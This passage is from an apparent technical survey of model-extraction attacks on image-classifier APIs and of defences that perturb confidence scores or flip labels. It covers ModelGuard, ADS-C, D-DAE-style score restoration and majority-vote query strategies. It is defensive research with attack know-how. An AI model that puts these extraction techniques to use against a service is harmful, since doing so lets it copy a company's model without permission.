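To find a harmful matrix, the defender simulates the attack by training a surrogate for one step on the altered scores. The defender then adjusts the matrix so that this step would make the surrogate less likely to give the target's label, while keeping that label's returned score high. A weight $\lambda$ balances these two aims. The defender repeats the process until the matrix barely changes.

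How the matrix spreads the noise matters as well as the amount. In one test on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 71.43% accuracy when the matrix spread the noise evenly. A learned matrix with the same amount of noise reduced that to 32.41%, though it also lowered the target's accuracy by about one percentage point more than the even matrix did.

Like GRAD², the method doesn't strictly preserve labels. The example matrix has its largest entries on the diagonal, but it turns [0.51, 0, 0.49] into [0.30, 0.25, 0.45], which changes the label from "dog" to "horse". Wu and colleagues therefore report the copy's accuracy for a given loss in the target's. For knowledge-limited attackers, the results were:

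| Target | No defence | Target loses 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.17% | 61.79% | 52.91% | 42.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.95% | 28.01% | 18.34% | 13.37% |
| Birds | 48.93% | 19.10% | 15.79% | 13.11% |

For distribution-aware attackers, they were:

| Target | No defence | Target loses 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.78% | 84.10% | 80.60% | 77.52% |
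| CIFAR-100 | 66.82% | 56.73% | 49.18% | 31.48% |
| Birds | 62.12% | 36.35% | 33.10% | 26.33% |

The defense hurt the attacker's copy less when the attacker had relevant images. When the CIFAR-10 target lost one point of accuracy, the knowledge-limited copy lost 23.4 points and the distribution-aware copy lost 7.7. The difference was small on bird images, where the copies lost 29.8 and 25.8 points, respectively. An attacker with true in-distribution data might lose less than either, but these experiments don't include one.

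Wu and colleagues also learned each matrix from the attacker's own queries, which favours the defender. But they found that a matrix learned from relevant pictures kept much of its effect against an attacker who used unrelated ones. The defence takes very little computation, since each answer needs only one matrix multiplication.

### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues kept all the constraints in the formal problem, including the unchanged top label, and solved it in two ways.

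ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trains on the returned scores as they are. Harm could then be the cross-entropy between the true and returned scores, but its usual form is hard to optimise here. Tang and colleagues swapped the roles of the two sets of scores, which gives a linear programme:

$$\min_q \ \sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

The logarithm is most negative for the class to which the target assigns the lowest probability, so the solution moves as much probability as possible to that class. For [0.70, 0.20, 0.10] and a limit of 0.60, the result is [0.40, 0.20, 0.40]. "Horse" gains the maximum of 0.30, all from "dog". The two classes are then tied, so the company would have to leave "dog" very slightly ahead.

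ModelGuard-S assumes that the attacker knows the defence and tries to work out the true scores. It protects them by giving many different sets of scores the same answer. For each top label, the company keeps an ordered list of representative score vectors, and handles a query as follows:

1. Compute the true scores and find the list for their top label.
2. If no vector on the list is within the distortion limit, add the true scores to the end of the list.
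3. Return the first vector on the list that is within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.60 and the list for "dog" contains only [0.70, 0.20, 0.10]. A clear photograph with scores [0.95, 0.03, 0.02] is 0.50 away, so the customer receives [0.70, 0.20, 0.10]. A photograph with scores [0.50, 0.05, 0.45] is 0.70 away, so its scores become a new entry and the customer receives them unchanged. The method returns the first match rather than the closest, so later additions to the list never change the answer to an earlier query, and an attacker learns nothing by sending the same picture again.

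Returning only the top label is an extreme case of the same idea, with one representative per class. Rounding is another, but it usually leaves too many distinct outputs to hide much.

The theory behind ModelGuard-S is a bound on how well anyone could recover the true scores. Let $P$ be all the true scores for the attacker's queries, $Q$ the returned ones, $\tilde{P}$ the attacker's reconstruction, and $n$ the number of scores. Then

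$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde{P}-P\rVert_2^2 \ \ge\ \frac{n}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{n}\,h(P\mid Q)\right).$$

The conditional entropy $h(P\mid Q)$ measures how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has seen the returned ones. If a single score is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width $w$, the entropy is $\ln w$, and the bound gives an average squared error of at least $w^2/17.1$. The best guess, the middle of the interval, has an average squared error of $w^2/12$, so the bound is correct but not tight.

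Confidence scores sum to one, so the last score is determined by the others, and the bound is informative only for the scores that are free to vary. The bound also doesn't apply to pictures that become new representatives, because the company returns their exact scores. It limits how well the attacker can recover scores but not how accurate the copy can be, because the top label remains correct.

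Tang and colleagues compared the defences against an attacker who made 50,000 queries with general ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet pictures and trained a copy directly on the answers. The table shows the copies' accuracies. None of the defences in the table changed the target's accuracy, and all except "top label only" kept the distortion to about 1.0 or less.

| Defence | Objects (256 classes) | Birds (200) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
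|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 87.32% |
| Rounding | 79.53% | 63.27% | 63.59% | 86.91% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 57.71% | 62.80% | 84.86% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 66.20% | 49.90% | 59.37% | 83.61% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 32.14% | 53.09% | 75.06% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 52.97% | 57.52% | 84.11% |
| Top label only | 72.47% | 49.10% | 55.54% | 83.51% |

With the distortion held near 1.0, the reverse sigmoid lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's results by only 2.5 points, far less than in the original tests. ModelGuard-W lowered the copy's results the most by a wide margin, but they fell below the labels-only baseline in the last row, which an attacker can always reach by ignoring the confidence scores. ModelGuard-S keeps the copy's results close to that baseline and still returns some information about confidence.

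How much of that information remains useful depends on the distortion limit. With limits up to 0.75, familiar pictures still had higher top scores than unfamiliar ones at least 80% of the time. In most cases, this rate stayed above 70% up to a limit of about 1.5. ModelGuard-S barely increased response times, while ModelGuard-W and Prediction Poisoning slowed the service noticeably.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

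*MISLEADER* (2025) trains another model to serve in the target's place instead of altering the target's scores. The training objective rewards the new model for agreeing with the target on the target's own training data and for making a simulated attacker's copy worse. Because agreement is only part of the objective, the new model can give different labels from the target.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) adds random noise to the logits, but only for accounts that a separate detector has flagged as suspicious. Other customers receive the true scores. A defender who wants to change the label can use stronger noise. When only two classes are in contention and their logits differ by $d$, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the top label unchanged with probability $\Phi(d/(\sqrt{2}\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $d = 2$, this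 probability is 92% when $\sigma = 1$ and 76% when $\sigma = 2$.

The same noise can greatly reduce one model's accuracy and barely affect another's, because some models produce much larger logits. Wang and colleagues therefore scale the noise to the typical gap between a model's top two logits. This let them choose how much accuracy a flagged account loses, and they came within 0.6% to 1.4% of the chosen accuracy on average. This does less harm than a ban to a customer flagged by mistake, but the customer still receives worse answers. The defence also relies on a detector to flag thieves, and a thief with in-distribution pictures looks much like a busy customer.

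The 2026 paper *ADS-C* returns to the original problem of leaving every label unchanged, and tests it on an attacker with unlabelled in-distribution pictures. It adapts a defence for language models, in which the company adds a penalty to the logarithm of each score:

$$q = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + \lambda\,\Delta\big)$$

$\Delta_k$ estimates how much worse a small surrogate would become if trained on a slightly higher probability for class $k$. The defender prepares two versions of the surrogate in advance, with weights shifted slightly in opposite directions, and computes $\Delta$ from the difference between their outputs. Each query therefore needs only two extra passes through a small network.

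A single value of $\lambda$ for all pictures worked badly, because classifiers are far more confident about some pictures than others. The CIFAR-10 target's median top score was above 0.99999, so a weak penalty had no visible effect on most of its answers. But 2.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 13.4% of CIFAR-100 pictures were close to changing label, and a penalty strong enough to affect the confident answers changed the labels of many uncertain ones. On CIFAR-100 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the copy lost 5.9 points and the target lost 12.2.

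*ADS-C* solves this by choosing $\lambda$ separately for each picture. If $t$ is the top class, class $k$ can't overtake it as long as

$$\lambda < \frac{\log p_t - \log p_k}{\Delta_k - \Delta_t}$$

for every class with $\Delta_k > \Delta_t$. For the photograph from the first section, with dog 0.90 and cat 0.07, the numerator for "cat" is 2.55. If the penalty favours "cat" by 2 units, $\lambda$ can be almost 1.28. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, where the numerator for the runner-up is about 14.4, it could be almost 7.2.

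Altering the scores while keeping every top label unchanged lowered the copies' accuracy by 29.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Causing the same loss with a single $\lambda$ would have lowered the targets' own accuracy by 32.9, 27.5 and 22.2 points, respectively. In-distribution pictures therefore don't protect an attacker who trains on the altered scores as they are.

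The paper describes the harm to honest users as exactly zero, but this counts only changes to the top label. The guarantee doesn't limit how much the scores are distorted, and the method works by making confident answers look less certain, so the scores may become much less useful to customers who rely on them. The defence also doesn't change the labels-only baseline.

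## Do altered confidence scores still protect when the attacker adapts?

A defence that alters confidence scores but leaves every top label unchanged can't make an informed attacker's copy worse than one trained on the labels alone, because the attacker can ignore the scores. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) made this objection in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*. Their attack used only top labels and no images related to the task. It took 8 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, while an earlier attack of the same kind took 4 billion.

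The most that a label-preserving defence can take from an informed attacker is therefore

$$A_{\text{scores}} - A_{\text{labels}},$$

where $A_{\text{scores}}$ is the accuracy of the best copy the attacker could train on unaltered scores, and $A_{\text{labels}}$ is the labels-only baseline.

The argument assumes that the defence leaves the top label unchanged on the attacker's own queries. Accuracy-constrained defences such as GRAD² and the noise transition matrix don't guarantee this, so the argument doesn't fully cover them. It also assumes that the attacker knows to ignore the scores, which the attacker can find out without inside knowledge. The attacker can hold back some of the answers, train one copy on the scores and another on the labels, and keep whichever copy agrees more often with the held-back labels. This test is reliable because the company leaves the labels unchanged for its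 customers' sake. It requires a second training run but no extra queries.

The baseline also depends on the attacker's pictures, starting network and training method, and a better method raises it.

### Which alterations can an attacker undo?

The simplest adaptation is to ignore the scores. A more ambitious attacker tries to recover the original scores. Whether this is possible depends mainly on whether the defense always turns different original scores into different returned scores.

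Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats, and the company multiplies its scores by a two-class transition matrix:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the original score for "dog" is $p$, the returned score is

$$q = 0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

A score of 0.90 becomes 0.58, and 0.55 becomes 0.51. The label never changes, because the altered score $q$ is above one half exactly when the original score $p$ is. An attacker who trains on the altered scores learns from a much weaker signal. But the alteration is one-to-one, so an attacker who knows the matrix can undo it by computing $p = (q-0.4)/0.2$, which turns 0.58 back into 0.90.

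The attacker may be able to estimate the matrix from the returned scores. When the target gives "dog" a probability of 1, the returned scores are the first row of the matrix, [0.6, 0.4]. Image classifiers often assign probabilities this close to 1, so many of the returned scores would nearly match one of the matrix's rows. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers who study mislabelled data estimate transition matrices from such "anchor points". Those researchers can also train a model without inverting the matrix, by multiplying the model's output by the matrix before comparing it with the labels. An attacker could do the same with the copy's output. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues tested only attackers who trained on the returned scores without correcting them, so the large losses they reported may not hold against an attacker who corrects for the matrix.

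An attacker who corrects for the perturbation could even undo changes to the label. The three-class matrix in the previous section turned [0.51, 0, 0.49] into [0.30, 0.25, 0.45], so an honest customer received "horse" instead of "dog". That matrix is also one-to-one, so an attacker who inverted it would get "dog" back.

Now suppose the company returns 0.75 for "dog" whenever "dog" scores highest. The original score could be anything from 0.5 to 1. If all these values are equally likely, even an attacker who knows the rule can do no better than guess 0.75, which is off by 0.125 on average. This alteration is many-to-one, so it destroys information. Returning only the top label does the same, and so does ModelGuard-S.

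Rounding can turn a one-to-one alteration into a many-to-one one. With the matrix above, rounding $q$ to two decimal places introduces an error of up to 0.005, which grows to as much as 0.025 when the attacker solves for $p$. If the matrix used 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the error could reach 0.25, and the attacker would recover little about $p$.

The reverse sigmoid falls in between, because its settings determine how often two different scores give the same result. In one of the tests described below, Tang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.008 and $\gamma$ to 0.2 to limit the distortion. This made the scores more useful to customers but also easier to restore, because before rescaling the formula is ambiguous only for scores within about 0.002 of zero or one.

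Adding random noise doesn't solve the problem if the company draws new noise for each query. Suppose it adds the noise to every logit. The logarithm of the ratio between two returned scores is then the true difference between their logits plus noise. An attacker who sends the same picture 16 times and averages these logarithms cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. The company can prevent this by always giving the same picture the same answer, but then the alteration is a fixed rule again.

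### Restoring scores without a formula

Many defences have no simple formula to invert. Lee and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a neural network to restore the scores instead. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, added a detector that works out which defence the company is using. As Tang and colleagues implemented the restoring step, it goes like this:

1. Train some small classifiers, called shadow models, on public labelled pictures.
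2. Run pictures through them and record their scores.
3. Apply the company's defence to those scores.
4. Train a restorer network to turn the altered scores back into the originals.
5. Run the target's answers through the restorer and train the copy on the results.

The attacker doesn't need the target's true scores, because the shadow models provide examples of scores before and after the alteration. Tang and colleagues used 20 shadow models to make a million such examples. They skipped the detector because they assumed the attacker already knew the defence.

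*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes a framework with the same two parts, detection and recovery. It reports that the framework improved copies' accuracy by up to 82.42% against four defences and showed promise against unknown defences in services from Microsoft Azure and Face++. *BESA* (2025) extends the approach to encoders, which return long lists of features instead of class scores.

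The best possible restorer, if the aim is the smallest average squared error, is the Bayes estimator:

$$\tilde{p}(q) = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid q\,]$$

This estimate is the average of all the original scores that could have produced the returned ones, weighted by how likely each is. If the defence is one-to-one, there is only one candidate and the attacker recovers it exactly, but a many-to-one defence leaves the attacker with an average of several. Suppose ModelGuard-S returns [0.70, 0.20, 0.10] for a picture, and three original scores are equally likely: [0.70, 0.20, 0.10], [0.95, 0.03, 0.02] and [0.60, 0.30, 0.10]. The attacker's estimate is then about [0.75, 0.18, 0.07], whichever of the three was the original.

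In principle, the attacker could list every possible set of scores, apply the defence to each and look up the target's answers in the resulting table. With 256 classes, the full table would be too large to build, so Tang and colleagues built a partial one with a million entries by generating 20 random sets of scores near each of the target's true answers.

A real attacker doesn't have those true answers. Tang and colleagues point out that their attacker isn't told which entry belongs to which picture, and that they tried not to place the entries too close to the truth. But the entries still help the attacker considerably. With their settings, a true top score of 0.70 produces entries with a standard deviation of about 0.05 when there are ten classes, and only 0.01 when there are 256. The partial Bayes attack is best treated as a stress test, and D-DAE as a more realistic attack. Both assume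 that the attacker can reproduce the defence exactly, including any secret surrogate it uses.

### The ModelGuard tests

Tang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these attacks, on the four targets from the previous section. The attacker knew each target's architecture and started from the same pre-trained network. The 50,000 queries were photographs, taken from ImageNet for the Caltech256 (256 object classes) and bird targets and from the smaller Tiny ImageNet for the two CIFAR targets. The comparison covered no defence, the six defences listed below, and adaptive misinformation, which gives misleading outputs only for unfamiliar queries.

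The previous section gave the accuracy of copies trained directly on the returned answers. The next table shows the accuracy of the best copy any attack produced.

| Defence | Caltech256 | Birds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 87.86% |
| Rounding | 81.76% | 66.33% | 64.83% | 87.37% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 82.81% | 71.35% | 65.44% | 86.58% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 82.80% | 71.16% | 65.25% | 87.20% |
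| ModelGuard-W | 80.83% | 67.69% | 62.54% | 85.63% |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.17% | 55.56% | 59.74% | 85.36% |
| Top label only | 75.81% | 53.33% | 61.19% | 86.16% |

On Caltech256, the partial Bayes attack raised the copy's accuracy from 66.20% to 82.80% against Prediction Poisoning, removing almost all of its protection, and from 56.02% to 80.83% against ModelGuard-W. Most of the label-preserving defences that alter scores resisted this attack only when they were allowed to distort the scores by more than about 1.5, out of a maximum of 2.

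D-DAE, the more realistic attack, had less extreme results. Against Prediction Poisoning, it raised the copy's accuracy to 80.16% on Caltech256, recovering most of the loss, and from 49.90% to 60.94% on birds, recovering about half. Against ModelGuard-W, it failed on all four targets and left the copies less accurate than if the attacker had trained on the altered scores. But an attacker whose restorer fails can still train on the labels instead, so this failure doesn't make ModelGuard-W an effective defense.

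Only ModelGuard-S and returning just the top label remained effective against every attack. This fits the theory, since both discard information that no restorer can recover. When Tang and colleagues let ModelGuard-S use more representative score vectors, the attacker recovered the scores more precisely and made a better copy. Rounding protected little because it also allows many distinct score vectors.

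Inconsistent answers to repeated queries gave the attacker little help. Tang and colleagues tested a variant that always returned the nearest representative, so an answer could change as the list of representatives grew. When all 50,000 pictures were sent a second time, between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the target. For these pictures, averaging the two answers brought the attacker much closer to the true scores, and the mean error on Caltech256 fell from 0.300 to 0.193. But less than 5% of the answers changed, too few to make the copy noticeably better.

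### How labels became scores again

In three of the four columns, the best copy made from top labels alone is more accurate than the best copy made against ModelGuard-S, even though ModelGuard-S returns the same labels plus altered scores. The reason is an attack called smoothing, in which the attacker crops and flips each photograph to make three versions, sends them all and averages the answers. If the labels that come back are "dog", "dog" and "cat", the average is 0.67 for "dog" and 0.33 for "cat", which gives the attacker a rough substitute for the scores the company hid.

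On Caltech256, smoothing raised the labels-only copy from 72.47% to 75.81%, and on CIFAR-100 from 55.54% to 61.19%. Smoothing uses three queries per picture, so part of the gain comes from having more answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about language models, criticises evaluations for treating the number of queries and the amount of data as a single budget. The distinction matters here too, because an attacker with few pictures may still be able to make many queries about each one.

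Against ModelGuard-S, Tang and colleagues' smoothing attacker averaged the returned scores. It could have averaged the top labels instead and done as well as against a service that returns only labels. For the best copy against ModelGuard-S on Caltech256, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, we should therefore use the figures in the table's last row. This reduces ModelGuard-S's protection on CIFAR-10 from 2.5 points to 1.7.

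ModelGuard-S is still useful, but mainly to customers, who keep a rough measure of confidence. The bird dataset was the only one where this extra information helped the attacker more than labels alone, by 2.2 points.

### Why protection depends on the task

The gap between the best copy with full scores and the best copy with only labels is the most that any label-preserving defence could have achieved in these tests. It varies widely:

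| Target | Classes | Target's accuracy | Best copy with scores | Best copy with labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 82.19% | 71.28% | 53.33% | 18.0 points |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 85.67% | 83.00% | 75.81% | 7.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 61.19% | 4.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.70% | 87.86% | 86.16% | 1.7 points |

Tang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the dataset's small number of classes, which makes the classifier easy to copy from labels alone. They conclude that no defence can protect it effectively without changing labels. The number of classes matters because an attacker who makes 50,000 queries gets an average of 5,000 labels per class for CIFAR-10 but only 250 for the birds.

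But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Caltech256 has more classes than the bird set and a much smaller gap. The difficulty of the classes probably matters too. Many bird species look alike, and the target's scores indicate which species a picture resembles, while its label gives only one. The attacker's ImageNet pictures also suited Caltech256 better, since they include many everyday objects but most contain no bird. Scores help an attacker most when the pictures don't fit the target's classes. The comparison is limited because the two CIFAR tests used a different network and different pictures from the other two.

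*ADS-C* gives another reason not to rely on the number of classes. Its Tiny ImageNet classifier had 200 classes, twice as many as its CIFAR-100 classifier, yet it was more confident. For a typical picture, it gave all the wrong classes a combined probability of 0.0004, compared with 0.006 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. The paper attributes this to the quality of the Tiny ImageNet classifier, which had started from a strong pre-trained network. The scores of a very confident classifier contain less information to protect.

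### When the attacker has in-distribution pictures

Tang and colleagues' attacker sent general photographs rather than in-distribution data, which makes scores more valuable and so makes defences look better. If every query showed a bird, each label would name a species that the picture really resembled, and the copy trained only on labels would improve. The copy trained on scores would improve too, but it has less room to improve because it is already closer to the target's accuracy. The gap between the two copies should therefore shrink, and so should the most that a defence can achieve. Shafran and colleagues' finding that scores added little for attackers with plenty of training pictures is consistent with this. For birds, some gap might remain, because two similar species can be hard to tell apart even in a good photograph.

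*ADS-C* tests such an attacker directly. The attacker had all 50,000 CIFAR training pictures without their labels, queried each once, and trained a small network from scratch on the answers. The defence altered the scores as strongly as the tests allowed while keeping every top label. The targets' accuracies were 92.70% on CIFAR-10 and 71.23% on CIFAR-100, and the copies' were as follows:

| What the copy trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
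|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scores | 81.44% | 47.34% |
| Altered scores | 51.80% | 29.95% |
| Top labels | 81.55% | 47.01% |

The researchers checked that the defence had not changed any labels in either set of 50,000 answers. An attacker who ignored the scores therefore lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The altered scores in *ADS-C* are worse training material than the labels beside them, so an attacker has no reason to train on the scores. *ADS-C* presents this as a success, but an attacker who wants a copy can use the labels instead. The paper excludes the labels-only attacker from its threat model, arguing that any accurate labeller would serve that attacker equally well. Shafran and colleagues make the same claim about the target as a source of labels. The claim may be right about the target's value to a thief, but by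 relying on it *ADS-C* concedes that the defence doesn't stop the copying.

Such an attacker could also reach higher accuracies than those in the table. The copies were small networks with no pre-training, and the attacker didn't add cropped or flipped versions of the pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network on 45,000 top labels and reached 95.39% on CIFAR-10, though they copied a more accurate target. A company therefore can't rely on 81.55% as the limit of a copy's accuracy.

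Another experiment in *ADS-C* suggests that the table understates how much unaltered scores help this attacker. Softening the CIFAR-100 target's scores with a temperature of 4, with no other alteration, raised the copy's accuracy by 4.7 points, to about 52%. Softening raised the Tiny ImageNet copy's accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's by 1.0. Attackers who receive unaltered scores with enough decimal places can soften them themselves. Using scores instead of labels could therefore gain the attacker about 5 points on CIFAR-100, which a defence could prevent, but nothing on CIFAR-10.

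Nobody has yet shown whether an attacker could restore the scores that *ADS-C* alters. The alteration depends on each picture and on a surrogate that the company keeps secret, so the attacker has no single formula to invert, and sending a picture again returns the same answer. The paper leaves attacks that estimate and subtract the alteration to future work. However, an attacker with in-distribution pictures would have little reason to try, because restoring the scores would gain them only those 5 points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10.

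## Can changing the labels themselves stop the copying?

A company can push a copy below the labels-only baseline by changing some of its top labels, but not by altering scores alone. However, nearly every changed label is also a wrong answer for an honest customer. The harm to the attacker depends on which labels the company changes and whether the same picture always gets the same wrong label.

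### New random errors on every query

Suppose a two-class service returns the wrong label with probability $\rho$, making a new random choice for each query, even for a repeated picture. As with random noise in the scores, the attacker can send each picture several times, but here keeps the most common answer. With $\rho = 0.1$, a single answer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three answers 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%.

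Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this into a general result, their Proposition 1. Take an attack that needs $q$ queries to copy an undefended classifier with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the defended classifier gives a wrong answer with probability at most $\rho$ on every input, and $\rho$ is below one half, an attacker can succeed with probability at least $1-2\delta$ using

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q \ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

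queries. For $q = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 124,000 queries at $\rho = 0.1$ and 1.98 million at $\rho = 0.4$.

These figures overstate the cost. At $\rho = 0$ the formula still gives 79,000 queries, although an attacker who always gets the right answer has no reason to repeat anything. A tighter figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. If the attacker sends each picture $r$ times, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most $e^{-r(1-2\rho)^2/2}$. The chance that any of the $q$ majorities is wrong is at most $q$ times that, which is no more than $\delta$ when

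$$r \ge \frac{2}{(1-2\rho)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}.$$

This requires 31 repeats per picture at $\rho = 0.1$ and 496 at $\rho = 0.4$, a quarter of what Proposition 1 allows for. At Amazon's Rekognition price of $0.001 per picture, an attacker with 1,000 pictures would pay $31 or $496 instead of $1.

Methods designed for noisy answers can do even better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Their largest example took 64 numbers as input. With no defence, they copied it almost exactly using 900 queries, which would cost $0.09 at Amazon's rate of $0.0001 per query. When the interface flipped 40% of its labels at random, they used a different algorithm and needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65. That algorithm requires the flip rate, but an attacker could estimate it by repeating a few queries.

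The company would add $3.56 to the attacker's costs, but it would give honest customers the wrong answer 40% of the time, when a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. Customers could also repeat their queries and take the majority answer, but they would have to pay for the repeats on every photograph.

With more than two classes, even a flip rate above one half may not stop the copying. If a ten-class service gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it still returns the right label 40% of the time and each wrong label only 6.7% of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the most common answer is then still likely to be the right one.

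### A fixed wrong answer for each picture

As with altered scores, a fixed secret rule keeps the attacker from undoing the changes by repeating queries. If the rule changes the label of one dog photograph to "ship", the classifier returns "ship" every time, so some labels in the attacker's training set stay wrong.

Learning from such data is an old problem. Angluin and Laird showed in 1988 that random errors make learning slower but not impossible, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Their argument compares how often different candidate models disagree with the noisy labels. Suppose there are two classes and the company has flipped a random share $\rho$ of the labels. A perfect copy of the target disagrees with a share $\rho$ of them. A candidate that differs from the target on a share $\varepsilon$ of pictures disagrees with

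$$\rho + \varepsilon(1-2\rho)$$

of them. With 10% flips and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, these rates are 10% and 14%. With 40% flips, they are 40% and 41%. The perfect copy still fits best, but the attacker needs more labels to see the difference. For a finite set $H$ of candidates, the candidate with the fewest disagreements is good enough with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of labels is at least

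$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\rho)^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

The earlier example had $2^{100}$ candidates and a noise-free bound of 1,479 queries. For the same candidates, this formula gives about 93,000 queries with 10% of labels flipped and 1.49 million with 40% flipped. Most of the increase from 1,479 to 93,000 comes from the formula being looser, since it gives 59,700 even with no flips. Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies that 59,700 by 1.6, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 25.

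The attacker is better off with ten classes than with two. If the company changes 40% of the labels and spreads the errors evenly, about 60% of the dog photographs keep the label "dog", and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 4.4%. A copy that learns the overall pattern still predicts "dog". In the formula, $1-2\rho$ becomes $1-\tfrac{10}{9}\rho$, so its value at 40% flips is 0.56 instead of 0.20.

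The next table applies this formula to a ten-class target with 97.14% accuracy, like the best CIFAR-10 target in the earlier experiments. The last column gives the number of labels required as a multiple of the number required with no flips.

| Labels changed | Accuracy customers receive | Right label's share | Each wrong label's share | Labels the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.2% | 99% | 0.1% | 1.02 times |
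| 10% | 87.5% | 90% | 1.1% | 1.3 times |
| 40% | 58.4% | 60% | 4.4% | 3.2 times |
| 60% | 39.0% | 40% | 6.7% | 9 times |

An attacker trains on thousands of the service's answers, so their errors partly cancel out, and the copy can in principle become more accurate than the service. A customer who sends one photograph gets only one answer, so nothing offsets an error in it.

Errors do the least damage when they are spread evenly across the wrong classes. If the company turned 40% of dogs into cats and none into anything else, "dog" would lead "cat" by only 60% to 40%, as in the two-class case. Wu and colleagues' learned noise matrix did far more damage than an even one. Even with uneven errors, the copy will predict the right label if that label remains the most common one and the copy learns the overall pattern.

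### Do deep networks learn the pattern or the errors?

The formula assumes the attacker picks the candidate with the fewest disagreements. A large network can reduce its disagreements to almost zero by memorising the wrong labels, so the defence depends on whether memorising them worsens its answers to other pictures.

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, trained networks on complete training sets in which they had changed 250 labels. Their purpose was to see whether the networks would remember the errors, but the results also show how a few fixed wrong labels affect an attacker with in-distribution data. These are the results for ResNet-34, at the point in training when accuracy was highest:

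| Task | Share of labels changed | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 250 wrong labels | Wrong labels remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.6% | 98.1% | 98% | 70% |
| Objects (256 classes) | 1.1% | 74.4% | 73% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 94.7% | 90% | 99% |

On traffic signs and the 256 kinds of object, the networks memorized most of the wrong labels and lost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the defender's classifier lost half a point of accuracy and the copy lost almost five. It would be unwise to rely on this result, because it compares single training runs and other tests found no such loss in the copy. When Szyller and colleagues copied the CIFAR-10 classifier with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, about 0.1% of which had wrong labels, the copy reached 88.41% accuracy, compared with 88.27% without the wrong labels.

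An attacker can also discourage memorising with dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, dropout reduced the share of wrong labels memorised from 92% to 25%, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. But DenseNet-121, another design with dropout, still memorised 97% to 98% of the wrong CIFAR-10 labels, probably because it had so much spare capacity. At most about 1% of the labels in these experiments were wrong, so the results don't show how a deep network would perform with 40%.

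### Errors near the boundary

Proposition 1 requires the chance of a wrong answer to stay below one half for every input. A company can get around this by making its answers almost random for borderline inputs and leaving its answers to clear ones unchanged. Customers then get most of their wrong answers on inputs that were already hard to classify.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed such a defence for linear classifiers in 2014. The company learns a distribution of accurate classifiers and draws a new one at random for each query. The classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary but disagree on inputs near it. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the 2014 paper reported no notable loss of accuracy for users. Across 15 datasets, the attacker's error was typically ten times as large as with a single fixed classifier, with or without ordinary random noise.

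The attackers in those tests searched for the boundary and then sent inputs close to it. This is efficient against an undefended classifier, but the defended classifier's answers are least reliable near the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the chance of a wrong answer on such queries averaged about one half, so an attacker learns nothing by repeating them and taking a vote.

They defeated the defence with a simpler method. The attacker picks inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ at random, evenly in all directions, and receives labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The estimate of the classifier is the direction of

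$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i.$$

Each input labelled $+1$ shifts the estimate towards that input, and each one labelled $-1$ shifts it away. Most random inputs are far enough from the boundary to get a reliable label. Inputs near the boundary get unreliable labels, but the shifts they cause go in both directions and largely cancel. The sum of all the shifts therefore points roughly towards the average of the company's classifiers, which is what the attacker wants.

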